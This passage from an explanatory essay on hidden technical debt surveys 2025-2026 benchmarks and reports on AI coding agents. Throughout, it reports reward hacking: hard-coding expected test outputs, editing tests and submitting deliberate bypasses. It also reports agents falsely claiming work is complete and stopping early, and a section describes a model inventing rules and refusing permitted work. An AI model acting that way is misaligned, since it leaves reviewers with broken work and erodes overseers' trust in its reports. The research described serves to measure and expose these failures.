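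The two sides also measured different things. In the 171 projects, any correction to a finished piece of work counted as a fault, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. Menzies and colleagues divided the total time spent on a review or test by the number of faults it found. If a team planned a new design task in response to a fault, the time spent on that task would presumably not count. Some of the studies Boehm drew on measured effort, while others measured calendar time or money.

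Most importantly for hidden debt, the 2016 study's data end at delivery, so they exclude the cost of correcting a customer's records or compensating someone for a wrong tax bill. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's charts show steep increases even before delivery, so their data should have shown some sign of those increases. That is a fair answer to Boehm, but the study still does not measure the cost after delivery.

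Project size probably explains much of the disagreement. The median project in the 2016 study had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code. Boehm had reported that costs rose less steeply on small projects. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may persist in very large or complex systems, or where engineering discipline is poor, but they have no data on such cases. The teams they studied were also unusually careful, and removed 44 per cent of faults before they began coding. Two of the four researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that developed the Team Software Process.

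How long a fault goes unfixed may matter less than how much other work depends on the faulty code. Suppose fixing a fault in the importer takes 15 minutes, and revising each part of the program that relies on it takes another 15. With two such parts, the repair takes 45 minutes, three times as long as the basic fix and similar to the largest increase in the 2016 data. With 99, it takes 25 hours, a hundred times as long as the basic fix. A small team that releases its work every two months and reviews it carefully will seldom face a repair that large, but a long project whose later stages all use the same faulty component could face one quickly.

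A reviewer can therefore expect a clumsy date routine that no other code depends on to take about as much work to fix in a year as it would now. Adding the missing currency field is likely to take much more work the longer it is left, because the omission affects every later stage.

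## How do AI coding agents pass checks without finishing the job?

Researchers can study hidden debt more directly in a coding agent's work than in a programmer's. They can set the same task hundreds of times, log every command the agent runs, and keep some tests hidden from it. Much of this research concerns reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose, such as by hard-coding the figures for three sample invoice files.

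In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of writing a general solution, or changed the test to match its code. Three months later, the company reported that its Claude 4 models hard-coded answers about two-thirds less often.

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1 per cent on a larger set of mostly software tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

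Shortcuts can be hard to tell from honest mistakes. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from later in 2025, avoids this problem by altering tests so that they contradict the written task. No honest solution can pass such a test, so every pass is a shortcut. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites cheating rates of up to 76 per cent for leading models on ImpossibleBench's more realistic tasks. Because honest work cannot succeed on these tasks, that figure is little evidence of how often models cheat on tasks they can do.

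### Are newer models better?

By late 2026, some models rarely cheated in such tests, while others did so most of the time. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for security and safety, put a range of them through 25 scenarios in which they could get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives these rates:

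| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

A developer can evidently train a capable model that seldom takes such shortcuts. It is less clear how far the low rates apply to everyday work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

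A model can also leave work undone by stopping early. The Russian technology site iXBT quotes figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) ("Anthropic denies that it trained Claude to sabotage users"). In 6 to 13 per cent of sessions in repeated programming tests of medium and high difficulty, Mythos 5.2 left work unfinished that it could have done, compared with 4 per cent for Fable 5.1. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, it stopped without running any experiments 63 per cent of the time.

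An Anthropic spokesman suggested that excessive caution might explain users' complaints about unfinished tasks. During long sessions, the model sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. Changing the instructions or the software around the model can make it stop early less often. Stopping early creates hidden debt when the agent reports that it has finished, because the reviewer then has to discover what is missing.

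Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. A manager deciding whether to give the model a two-week job would reach opposite conclusions from those two figures.

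### How much do visible tests overstate?

SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures how much agents leave undone when they can see the tests. It has 30 programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. The researchers' own solutions range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code.

For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code full of stubs, and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. Each visible test checks a single feature. An average of 93 held-out tests then combine those features. In a database, for example, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the researchers' own solution to each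 task passes both sets. They define

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The researchers ran about 2,000 trials with three coding tools: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that they paired with several other models. Nearly all the models got close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though none closed the gap completely.

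The gap also tended to be larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues looked at its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. This rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. Among tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

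Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), so this trend can't reliably predict the gap for a particular program. Some short programs have features that interact awkwardly, and some long ones divide into independent parts. A small gap also doesn't always mean that the program works well. A compiler that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero because it fails both sets of tests.

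Three of the programs show how little a visible score can reveal.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" made of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

The first was a 2,900-line table of the outputs that the visible tests expected, and it could not compile anything else. Codex wrote the table, but earlier in the same run it had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. The search procedure that managed the run tried several versions and favoured those that passed the most visible tests, so it dropped the compiler and kept the table. A reviewer who wanted a working compiler would have been much better off with the version that scored 53 per cent.

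The database was an example of feature isolation, because its parts didn't share information about tables and columns. As a result, a query that grouped the results of a join failed. The failure was real, but this task had only 15 visible and 11 held-out tests, so the exact size of its gap means little.

Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Feature isolation and missed edge cases were much more common, especially among weaker models. A reviewer who looks only for cheating in an agent's code will therefore miss most of the problems.

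Longer runs improved some programs, but the worst gaps persisted and often grew. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found a similar pattern when agents tried to make code faster. In 43 of its tasks, agents worked on small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the small program by itself, and the held-out measure was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. In 74 per cent of cases, the agent sped up the program without speeding up training. The difference between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

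### Gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which goes too far. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of ordinary mistakes, or because its author did not generalise far enough. They count a case as hacking only with further evidence, such as answers copied from the visible tests.

An agent can produce a large gap between visible and held-out test results without taking shortcuts. Suppose each feature of a program works in 90 per cent of the situations where it might be used, and the agent has fixed every fault that the visible tests expose, so the program passes all of them. If a held-out test needs three features to work in new situations, and their faults are independent, the program passes it 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the time. With five features, it passes 59 per cent of the time. If the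 tests of larger programs tend to combine more features, the gap will grow with program size even if the agent never takes a shortcut.

The study of graphics-chip code has a similar weakness. If the small program takes only 1 per cent of training time, doubling its speed saves 0.5 per cent, which normal variation between runs could easily hide. So an agent could do exactly what it was asked and still count as a reward hacker.

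Khalifa and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by building a task where they could calculate both scores exactly. A model has to combine some numbers using arithmetic to reach a target, as in the television game *Countdown*, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. If the test passes but the answer is wrong, the model has cheated.

The researchers used the puzzle to study how models learn to cheat. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. They trained smaller models to imitate the whole collection, then trained them further with a reward for passing. After this, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before any training, cheating stayed close to zero throughout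 the same further training.

The filter kept every solution that passed, which made it a gate too, and the few fake solutions it let through did great damage at the next stage. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after imitating the same examples, and without any imitation, six of the eight models tested did not learn to cheat. All the models were small by 2026 standards, and the task takes a single step, so these rates are weak evidence of how a leading agent would behave on a long project.

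Ordinary programming problems had no exact second score, so Khalifa and colleagues used another model to judge whether each solution that passed the visible tests was a hack. It flagged up to 41 per cent of the passing solutions produced after both stages of training. Its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial, so the study, though designed to separate gaming from inability, relied partly on judgement.

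An agent that is simply unable to finish a job can still produce work that looks nearly finished. *Take It From Here* (2026) tested agents that had to take over and change an existing project. In one condition, the agents received a correct statement of what the project should do after the change. Their projects built successfully 96 per cent of the time and passed the regression tests 91 per cent of the time, but passed the tests of the requested change only 9 per cent of the time. Regression tests check that earlier behaviour still works, so an agent can often pass them by leaving the old features alone. A manager who checked only the build and the regression tests would have approved about nine in ten projects, although most of the new work was missing or wrong.

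A reviewer who relies on the visible result will wrongly conclude that the job is finished, whatever the cause. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Telling an agent not to cheat, or penalising it for cheating, might change its behaviour if it fakes a compiler it could have written, but would not help if it mistakenly believes its database is finished.

### How often do agents try to cheat on long jobs?

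*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 20 large tasks, such as writing a clone of the messaging service Slack or rewriting the Kubernetes server-management system in another programming language. The researchers estimated that each task would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, and gave the agents 2 to 10 hours. They tested 13 combinations of model and coding tool five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30 per cent of its runs.

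They then used an AI judge to help search the record of each run for attempts to bypass the work or the tests. The judge gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant the agent had taken at least one step towards a shortcut, and 0.85 or more meant it had submitted work containing a deliberate bypass.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent took a step towards a shortcut | 13.8% |
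| Agent submitted a deliberate bypass | 10.2% (132 runs) |
| Submitted bypass earned a pass | 0% |

About three-quarters of the runs with any sign of a shortcut therefore ended with one in the submitted work. The benchmark's defences caught all 132. That is encouraging, but the search could find only attempts that left traces. An agent that quietly guessed what the hidden tests contained and built only for those would have appeared in the table as an honest success. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are lower bounds, and the zero in the last row is also one.

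The rates also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26 per cent of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5 per cent, a single run. The coding tool made a difference too. In a closer look at a sample of failed runs, cheating was a factor in 24 per cent of GPT-5.5's failures with OpenAI's Codex and 57 per cent (24 of 42) with the open-source Terminus 2. The second figure is imprecise because the sample was small, but the difference suggests that a rate measured with one tool may not hold for the same model with another.

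Most failures had nothing to do with cheating. The researchers classified 526 failed runs by their main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Submitted code that did not work | 41.6% |
| Ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| Stopped too early | 7.6% |
| Checked its own work poorly | 4.0% |

The last row understates how often agents tested their work poorly, because the researchers assigned each run only one main cause. In all but two of the 526 runs, they also saw signs that the agent had not tested its work properly. Better testing might have exposed the fault before the agent submitted its work, though an agent that finds a fault may still be unable to fix it.

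In one attempt at the Slack clone, the server passed a large number of automated tests, including tests of sending messages and recovering from a crash, but users couldn't get into the program because the registration window blocked everything else. An AI agent found the fault in a second check, when it opened the program in a browser and tried to use it as a customer would.

### What do agents claim when they hand over?

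A reviewer who doesn't read the code may rely on the agent's closing message, which usually lists what the agent has built. In the Angular experiment by Ma and colleagues, these messages could be badly wrong. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that the library was complete and listed its services for selecting, sorting and resizing, but the demonstration page used none of them.

Ma and colleagues examined 44 functions across the 11 runs where agents used the tests. The library's version was unused in 12 cases and missing in 8. An unused version is harder to notice than a missing one, because a reviewer who opens the library will find code for sorting and assume that the sorting tests ran it.

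The agents' working notes suggest how this happened. Agents without the tests planned around the library's users, and one described its aim as reusable pieces "rather than a demo". Agents with the tests focused more on the tests. One wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", referring to the program that runs the tests. Such notes may not fully explain an agent's behaviour, but in this case they match the code it delivered.

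Having the tests also changed parts of the work that weren't scored. In all three runs where Claude didn't have the tests, it included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 test files of its own. In the six runs where it had the tests, it included neither, even though the library worked properly in four of them. Anyone maintaining those four libraries would inherit technical debt that a perfect score of 222 doesn't reflect.

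Ma and colleagues do not consider this cheating, because the tests were fair. They think the agents lack the habit of checking what they deliver the way a user would. Agents without the tests had the same weakness. They checked their work with small tests of individual parts, which missed many faults in how the table responded to clicks and key presses. One agent decided against testing its library in a real browser because "the unit tests cover the logic", and the library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

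Newer agents also rely too much on their own tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on changes to real software projects. The agents got about 95 per cent of requests right when given one at a time. But an agent submits its work once its own tests pass, so the remaining 5 per cent looks as finished as the rest.

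### What did Claude's C compiler leave out?

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described an attempt to have 16 Claude agents write a compiler for the programming language C. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, they produced around 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler could build a working Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. It also passed about 99 per cent of the tests in most of the compiler suites he tried, including the "torture tests" for GCC, a widely used C compiler.

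Carlini acknowledged several gaps in the agents' compiler. On ordinary PCs, Linux starts by running a small piece of code in an old 16-bit mode of the processor. The compiler could not make this code small enough, so it called GCC for that part. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and he used GCC's for his demonstration. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC with all optimisations switched off. It could build many existing projects, but not all.

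All of this debt was declared, so anyone thinking of using the compiler could read the list and decide whether the gaps mattered. Relying on GCC's assembler and linker was also a reasonable way to divide the work, as long as people knew about it. Desai and colleagues set a similar task in their benchmark and explicitly allow agents to use GCC for assembling and linking, but not for compiling the C code.

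Zhao and colleagues later ran the compiler through SpecBench, which the compiler's developers had not used. It passed 97.8 per cent of the 46 visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap was 55 points when agents attempted the same task under one of SpecBench's automated search procedures.

Nearly all of the difference came from programs that a C compiler ought to reject. Claude's compiler accepted programs that passed three numbers to a function that takes two, defined the same variable twice, or tried to store text as a decimal number. GCC rejects all three. The torture tests check that correct programs produce correct results, so an agent could work through the whole suite without making its compiler detect errors. Carlini's list of limitations did not mention that the compiler accepts invalid programs.

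Programmers constantly make mistakes and rely on the compiler to catch many of them before the program runs. Someone who compiled only correct programs would never notice if the compiler failed to do this. The bookkeeping firm would have a similar problem if its importer read every valid invoice correctly but also stored a plausible tax figure for a delivery note.

The overall score of 83.3 per cent depends heavily on how many tests of each kind SpecBench happened to include:

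| Kind of held-out test | Number |
|---|---|
| Programs from the GCC torture tests | 150 |
| Programs that combine several features | 88 |
| Invalid programs that the compiler should reject | 61 |

The compiler failed about 50 of the 299 test programs. Zhao and colleagues report that it passes all the torture tests and over 97 per cent of the valid programs that combine features. If so, about 48 of the failures were among the 61 invalid programs, which gives a pass rate of about 99 per cent on valid programs and 21 per cent on invalid ones.

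Half of the held-out tests also came from the suite the agents had used during development. Without those 150 tests, the compiler's score would drop to about 66 per cent and the gap would more than double to about 31 points. Neither figure is more correct than the published one, but a reviewer would learn far more from the separate results than from any single percentage.

Zhao and colleagues say the compiler was built "under continuous human supervision" and present it as evidence that careful human guidance does not remove the gap. But by Carlini's account, he designed the tests and the system that coordinated the agents, then mostly left them to work. The compiler is therefore better evidence of how much the choice of tests shapes a project. Carlini drew a similar lesson, warning that unless the tests are nearly perfect, Claude will solve the wrong problem.

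When an agent rewrites an existing program, a reviewer can also run the original to get the right answer for any input. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic claims that these models helped its engineers move software between systems when this would otherwise have been infeasible. One task in SWE-Marathon is to write a Rust version of a Java program that draws networks, and about 560 tests compare its output with the original's, byte for byte.

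But the agents in the Angular experiment also had a complete working original, and the tests compared their version with it closely. The original could show how a sorted table should look on the screen, but not whether another application could reuse their sorting code.

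## Do later stages repair what they inherit from agents?

In most of the experiments described so far, the agent's work ended when it submitted its code. On a real project, somebody then builds the next stage on that code, often another agent or the same agent in a new session with no memory of the last one. Researchers have therefore begun to chain tasks so that each one starts from the code left by the previous one.

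### How much worse do agents do on their own code?

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent unit of work such as a feature and its related fixes. The agent gets a written specification for each milestone and works in the same copy of the code throughout. Submitting a milestone unlocks the ones that depend on it. The tests run on a separate copy, so the agent can keep building on its own mistakes.

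An average milestone has 17 tests of new behaviour and more than 6,200 regression tests. Deng and colleagues measure progress on the two kinds separately:

recall = new tests that now pass / new tests required

precision = (new tests that now pass + 1) / (new tests that now pass + regression tests broken + 1)

The combined score uses the same formula as the F1 score, so it is low if either recall or precision is low. Suppose an agent gets 15 of 17 new tests to pass and breaks 5 old ones. Its recall is 88 per cent, its precision 76 per cent and its combined score 82 per cent. If it instead damages a shared component and breaks 100 old tests, its recall stays the same, but its precision falls to 14 per cent and its combined score to 24 per cent.

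Agents scored over 80 per cent when they started each milestone from the developers' own code. When they had to build on their earlier work, the best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38 per cent. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93 to 21 per cent. No model fully completed more than about 13 per cent of the milestones, and most of the completed ones came early and depended on little else.

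Agents kept adding working features at a fairly steady rate, but broken older features accumulated, which Deng and colleagues call a snowball effect. They followed each test that Claude Opus 4.6 broke until the agent repaired the damage or the run ended. Late in a run, failures came increasingly from faults already in the code, or from damage that stopped tests from running at all. For most of the run, agents took about as many turns per milestone as from a fresh start, or fewer. The number rose sharply near the end, which Deng and colleagues attribute to rework, so some of the debt did surface, but only after the agent had built most of the project on it.

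*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (2026) reports a smaller effect in chains of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). It finds that testing agents on one request at a time overstates their success by up to 20 percentage points, because it leaves out the "spillover" from earlier buggy or inefficient code.

The models in SWE-Milestone date from early 2026 or before, but newer ones have similar trouble. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps. Each step was a substantial request, such as moving a program to the next version of a programming language, and had a time limit of two to four hours. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 57 per cent of its steps but completing every step in only 18.5 per cent of its runs.

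Across nine models, agents passed 70 per cent of the steps that followed a success and 14 per cent of those that followed a failure. Inherited faults would produce this pattern, but so would difficult tasks, because an agent that cannot write a working database will probably fail at every version of it. Most of the tests also recheck earlier behaviour, so an agent can fail a new step because of an old fault even if its new work is correct. Zeng and colleagues propose separating the two explanations in future by also starting each step from a correct solution.

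SWE-Milestone does include such a comparison, but its score has a related problem. A test that breaks at the second milestone presumably counts against every later milestone until somebody repairs it. The fall from 80 to 38 per cent therefore reflects both harder new work and earlier breakage that nobody has repaired.

### The same task from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes, taken from 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, the agent does the same task twice, once from the code the developers had at that point and once from the code it produced itself. The instructions, time limits and hidden tests are identical. For the invoice program, this would mean asking an agent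 to write the tax stage once on top of a good importer and once on top of its own.

The researchers first replayed the developers' changes in order and confirmed that the tests from earlier changes kept passing, except for a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code is responsible. They ran five coding systems with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of results. As a check, they compared the two sets of runs on the first task, where both start from the same code. The runs that would go on to use the agent's own code scored only 1.8 points higher.

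Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. If success also required every earlier test to pass, it fell from 33.6 to 19.6 per cent, a drop of 14.0 points. The results depended heavily on what the agents had inherited:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Change in success on the new task alone |
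|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

About two-thirds of the later tasks began with an inherited failure, mostly because the agents had often failed the preceding task. On average across the ten combinations of system and model, they solved about 43 per cent of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks started from code that was already wrong or incomplete.

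The figure of 1.9 per cent is partly built into the measure, since an agent that does the new task perfectly still fails unless it also repairs the old fault. But agents also did worse on the new task itself. One project, unidiff, is a library for reading files that describe changes to code. The first task was to let it read such a description from a piece of text. The developers and the agent prepared the text differently:

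```python
StringIO(text)        # developers: keeps the line endings
text.splitlines()     # agent: drops the line endings
```

The agent's version failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept text. The agent passed when it started from the developers' code and used their method, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting method into the new part and failed again.

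The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code passed all its tests. Pan and colleagues then removed 10 tasks that the agent had already solved by accident and 18 where they could not tell whether it had. On the remaining 619, agents did 2.7 points better when starting from their own code, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. This range is compatible with no difference or a modest advantage, but hardly with a disadvantage. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used about the same amount of text and computation, with a median difference of around 3 per cent.

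Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt coding agents leave is mainly failing tests, and that their code is otherwise as good to build on as the developers' own. A reviewer should therefore worry more about whether earlier stages still work than about unfamiliar style.

Agents can also break working code that they inherit. Starting from the developers' code, they solved about 46 per cent of the later tasks, but only 34 per cent with all earlier tests still passing. About a quarter of the changes that seemed successful had therefore broken something from an earlier task.

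### Why do agents leave inherited failures alone?

In SWE-Maintain, agents had little chance to find the old faults. They never saw the hidden tests, began each task in a new session and received instructions with a median length of 24 words. Nobody asked them to check earlier work. In 28 per cent of the cases with inherited failures, the previous session had produced no valid change, so the next agent would have had to notice a missing feature without knowing that anyone had asked for it. A human programmer in the same position might well also have left the fault alone.

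The experiment therefore measures what happens to hidden debt, and does not test whether agents would repair a failure they could see. In 26 per cent of the cases, the hidden-test failures involved missing names or mismatched function calls, some of which may only mean that the agent chose a different name from the developers. But agents also did 4.4 points worse on the new task when the inherited code ran normally but gave wrong results, so naming differences do not explain the whole effect.

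Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, made the test easier by asking an agent to do the same job that a predecessor had left unfinished. They collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete but failed its hidden tests. They then gave another agent the original request and the predecessor's code, without mentioning the earlier attempt. In the 165 cases involving ordinary code repositories, the inherited work was usually nearly right, passing a median of 98.4 per cent of the hidden tests.

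| Agent | Success from a fresh start | Success from inherited work | Failed runs that ended with exactly the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

All five agents did worse when they inherited a job that was 98 per cent finished than when they started from scratch. When they did the whole task themselves, they passed 73 to 88 per cent of the outstanding tests, so they were usually capable of the missing part. When they started from the inherited code, they passed only 14 to 48 per cent of those tests. They could have discarded that code and started again, but none did.

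Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias: the agent decides what remains to be done from the existing work, without checking that work against the request. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked through an inherited encryption feature, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted without changing any files. It reported that it had implemented the feature. Eleven hidden tests still failed, although the model had passed all eleven when it started from scratch.

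The agents read the inherited changes in every run. They often opened files their predecessor should have changed, but seldom edited them. Runs that kept more of the old code succeeded less often. GPT-6 Sol behaved somewhat differently. In 11 of 30 failed runs the researchers examined, it identified the fault and tried to repair it, but the repair did not work. Telling such an agent to be more suspicious would probably help less than giving it a better way to check its repair.

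The request did not mention that the work was incomplete, which makes the agents' trust easier to understand. The study also did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and more capable models may do better. In Multi-step SWE, however, some agents disregarded evidence they had seen. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that a program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because it matched the code from the previous release, and stopped with more than three hours left.

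Agents sometimes follow written instructions over inherited code. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes 39 trials in which a project's written standard contradicted its working code. The agents followed the standard every time, even when it led to worse code. An out-of-date instruction file can therefore pass on an old mistake just as faulty code can.

The same paper helps explain why inherited gaps are hard to see. Its experiments withheld facts that an agent needed, such as the rules for moving to a new version of a library. In 154 trials on four invented upgrades, no agent completed the job, although nearly all did well when the prompt contained the rules. Agents without the facts usually guessed a value or made up a file. Some reported that they were blocked, in anywhere from none to all of the trials depending on the model. The next stage therefore tends to inherit work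 that looks finished.

In the earlier estimate for the importer, a clean tax stage is reassuring if later stages expose hidden gaps four times in five, but means little if they do so one time in ten. In SWE-Maintain, agents got everything to pass 23.7 per cent of the time when they started from the developers' code, but 1.9 per cent of the time on the same tasks when they started from agents' code, which is about one-twelfth as often. This suggests that one in ten is the closer figure when the next builder is an agent that can't run the earlier tests, although the results measure repair, and an agent might notice and report a gap without managing to fix it.

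How useful an agent's report is depends on the model. In Multi-step SWE, the two Claude models mentioned specific gaps in 68 and 52 per cent of the steps they failed, whereas no other model did so in more than 37 per cent. Across all models, when an agent reported a step as complete and named no problem, the step had failed 57 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate was 65 per cent, so a reviewer could learn very little from an unqualified claim of success.

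### Does the code itself get worse?

Code debt can build up even when every test passes, as in the importer with forty copies of the same routine. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 36 programming problems that have 196 checkpoints in total. The agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it several times. It never sees the tests, and the instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to design the internal structure itself.

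In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first it only has to handle Python, then also JavaScript and C++, and by the last checkpoint Go, Rust and Java as well. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few complicated functions. The measure starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than its number of branches. Each function gets a mass that also takes its length into account:

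mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with a complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the importer has ten small functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4, and one large function with 64 lines and a complexity of 20. Each small function has a mass of 16 and the large one has a mass of 160, so erosion is 50 per cent. A new customer's layout then requires 36 more lines and nine more branches. Erosion rises to 64 per cent if the programmer adds them all to the large function, but falls to 44 per cent if the programmer divides them equally among three new functions.

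Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns the researchers consider wasteful, such as building a list step by step when a single expression would do.

Structural erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one problem with eight checkpoints, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 to 240 lines and became seven times as complex. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, 14.8 per cent of the time.

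Code written by people also gets worse over time, but less so. Orlanski and colleagues sampled the histories of 473 open-source Python projects and found that erosion had risen in 53 per cent of them. Average erosion was 0.34 in the projects' latest versions, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19, compared with 0.44. The comparison is rough because the agents wrote small programs from scratch, while many of the projects were mature and had users and reviewers. The verbosity measure also counts wasteful patterns that the researchers chose partly by looking at agents' habits, but almost all of the increase in verbosity during the agents' runs came from duplicated code, which does not depend on those patterns.

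Better instructions reduced erosion and verbosity from the start. The researchers tried one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a written plan before any code. The paper's abstract puts the initial reduction at up to a third for both measures, but its summary of results puts it at up to 62 per cent for erosion and 35 per cent for verbosity. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion over whole runs fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and its average verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21.

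Neither prompt generally slowed the later decline, although GPT-5.4's code improved over its runs when the model had the list of bad habits. The instructions may still be worthwhile, because if two programs decline at the same rate, the one that starts cleaner will stay cleaner. But they raised the average cost per checkpoint by 12 per cent, and GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at only 9.2 per cent of checkpoints with the list, down from 14.8 per cent. That is a difference of 11 checkpoints out of 196, some of which could be due to chance.

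### Inherited failures or code debt?

SWE-Maintain (Pan et al.) appears to show that agents' code does not harm the next agent if it passes its tests, while SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al.) shows the code getting steadily worse. These results are compatible because SWE-Maintain measured whether the next agent succeeded, whereas SlopCodeBench measured the structure of the code. SlopCodeBench did not give the same later task to agents starting from cleaner code.

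As the programs in SlopCodeBench grew, the share of checkpoints where agents passed all the tests of the main functions fell from 65 per cent at the start to 36 per cent at the end. But later checkpoints may be harder, and the study cannot show how much of the drop was due to messy code.

The prompts offer some indirect evidence. They cut erosion by more than half, which should have helped agents pass later checkpoints if erosion seriously hindered the next session. But GPT-5.5 passed fewer checkpoints overall with the prompts. Its results on the main functions hardly changed with the written plan and fell slightly with the list of bad habits. This supports Pan and colleagues only weakly, because the instructions may have distracted the agent from getting the program to work, which could hide a benefit from the cleaner code.

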